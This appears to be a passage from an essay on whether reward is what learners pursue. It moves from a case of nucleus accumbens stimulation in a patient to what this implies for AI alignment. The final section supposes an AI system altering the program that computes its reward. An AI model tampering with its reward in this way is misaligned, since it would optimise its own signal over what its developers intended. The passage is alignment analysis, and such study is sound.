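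Patients have also turned down stronger stimulation. In 2012, German doctors described a man who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At the highest voltage they tried, he felt ecstatic but overwhelmed, and he settled for a lower one. The next day he asked for a slightly higher setting to be a little happier, and the doctors refused. He seems to have wanted more of the feeling, but not as much as he could get.

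Refusing a reward electrode is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems. A planner that chooses whatever its learned values rate highest might turn down the electrode only because it has never experienced one. Turner himself suspects that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people want many things besides reward, that many also want pleasure to some degree, and that direct stimulation can sometimes override their other desires.

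### What carries over to AI

Some conclusions about AI don't depend on this neuroscience. Good performance in training alone isn't enough to show what a system is pursuing, because seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward when every door is red. In algorithms like REINFORCE, reward changes the policy, but the equations don't require the policy to represent reward. Neither point rules out a system that pursues reward, which would also score well in training. Researchers can look for that goal in AI systems directly, without settling how dopamine works.

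How much comfort the human example offers about AI depends on disputed science. If a few simple rewards and a general learning rule are enough to make people love their friends, engineers might get something similar from a fairly simple training signal. If human affection requires hundreds of specialised innate circuits, as Byrnes's theory of the steering subsystem suggests, an AI system without them may develop nothing like it. His argument that the brain credits the candy before it credits its own reward signal also assumes that the brain learns from prediction errors. The argument would need rethinking if dopamine only sets the learning rate, or if the brain learns by tracing rewards back to their causes.

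Most people can't reach their own reward circuits without a surgeon, whereas an AI system might be able to alter the program that calculates its reward. If people avoid wireheading mainly because it is difficult, their example is weak evidence about a system that could do it easily. The example is more relevant if people avoid wireheading because they already care about other things, but engineers would still have to get the system to care about the right things first. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats it as an open question which reward function, if any, would lead an AGI to care about human welfare for its own sake.
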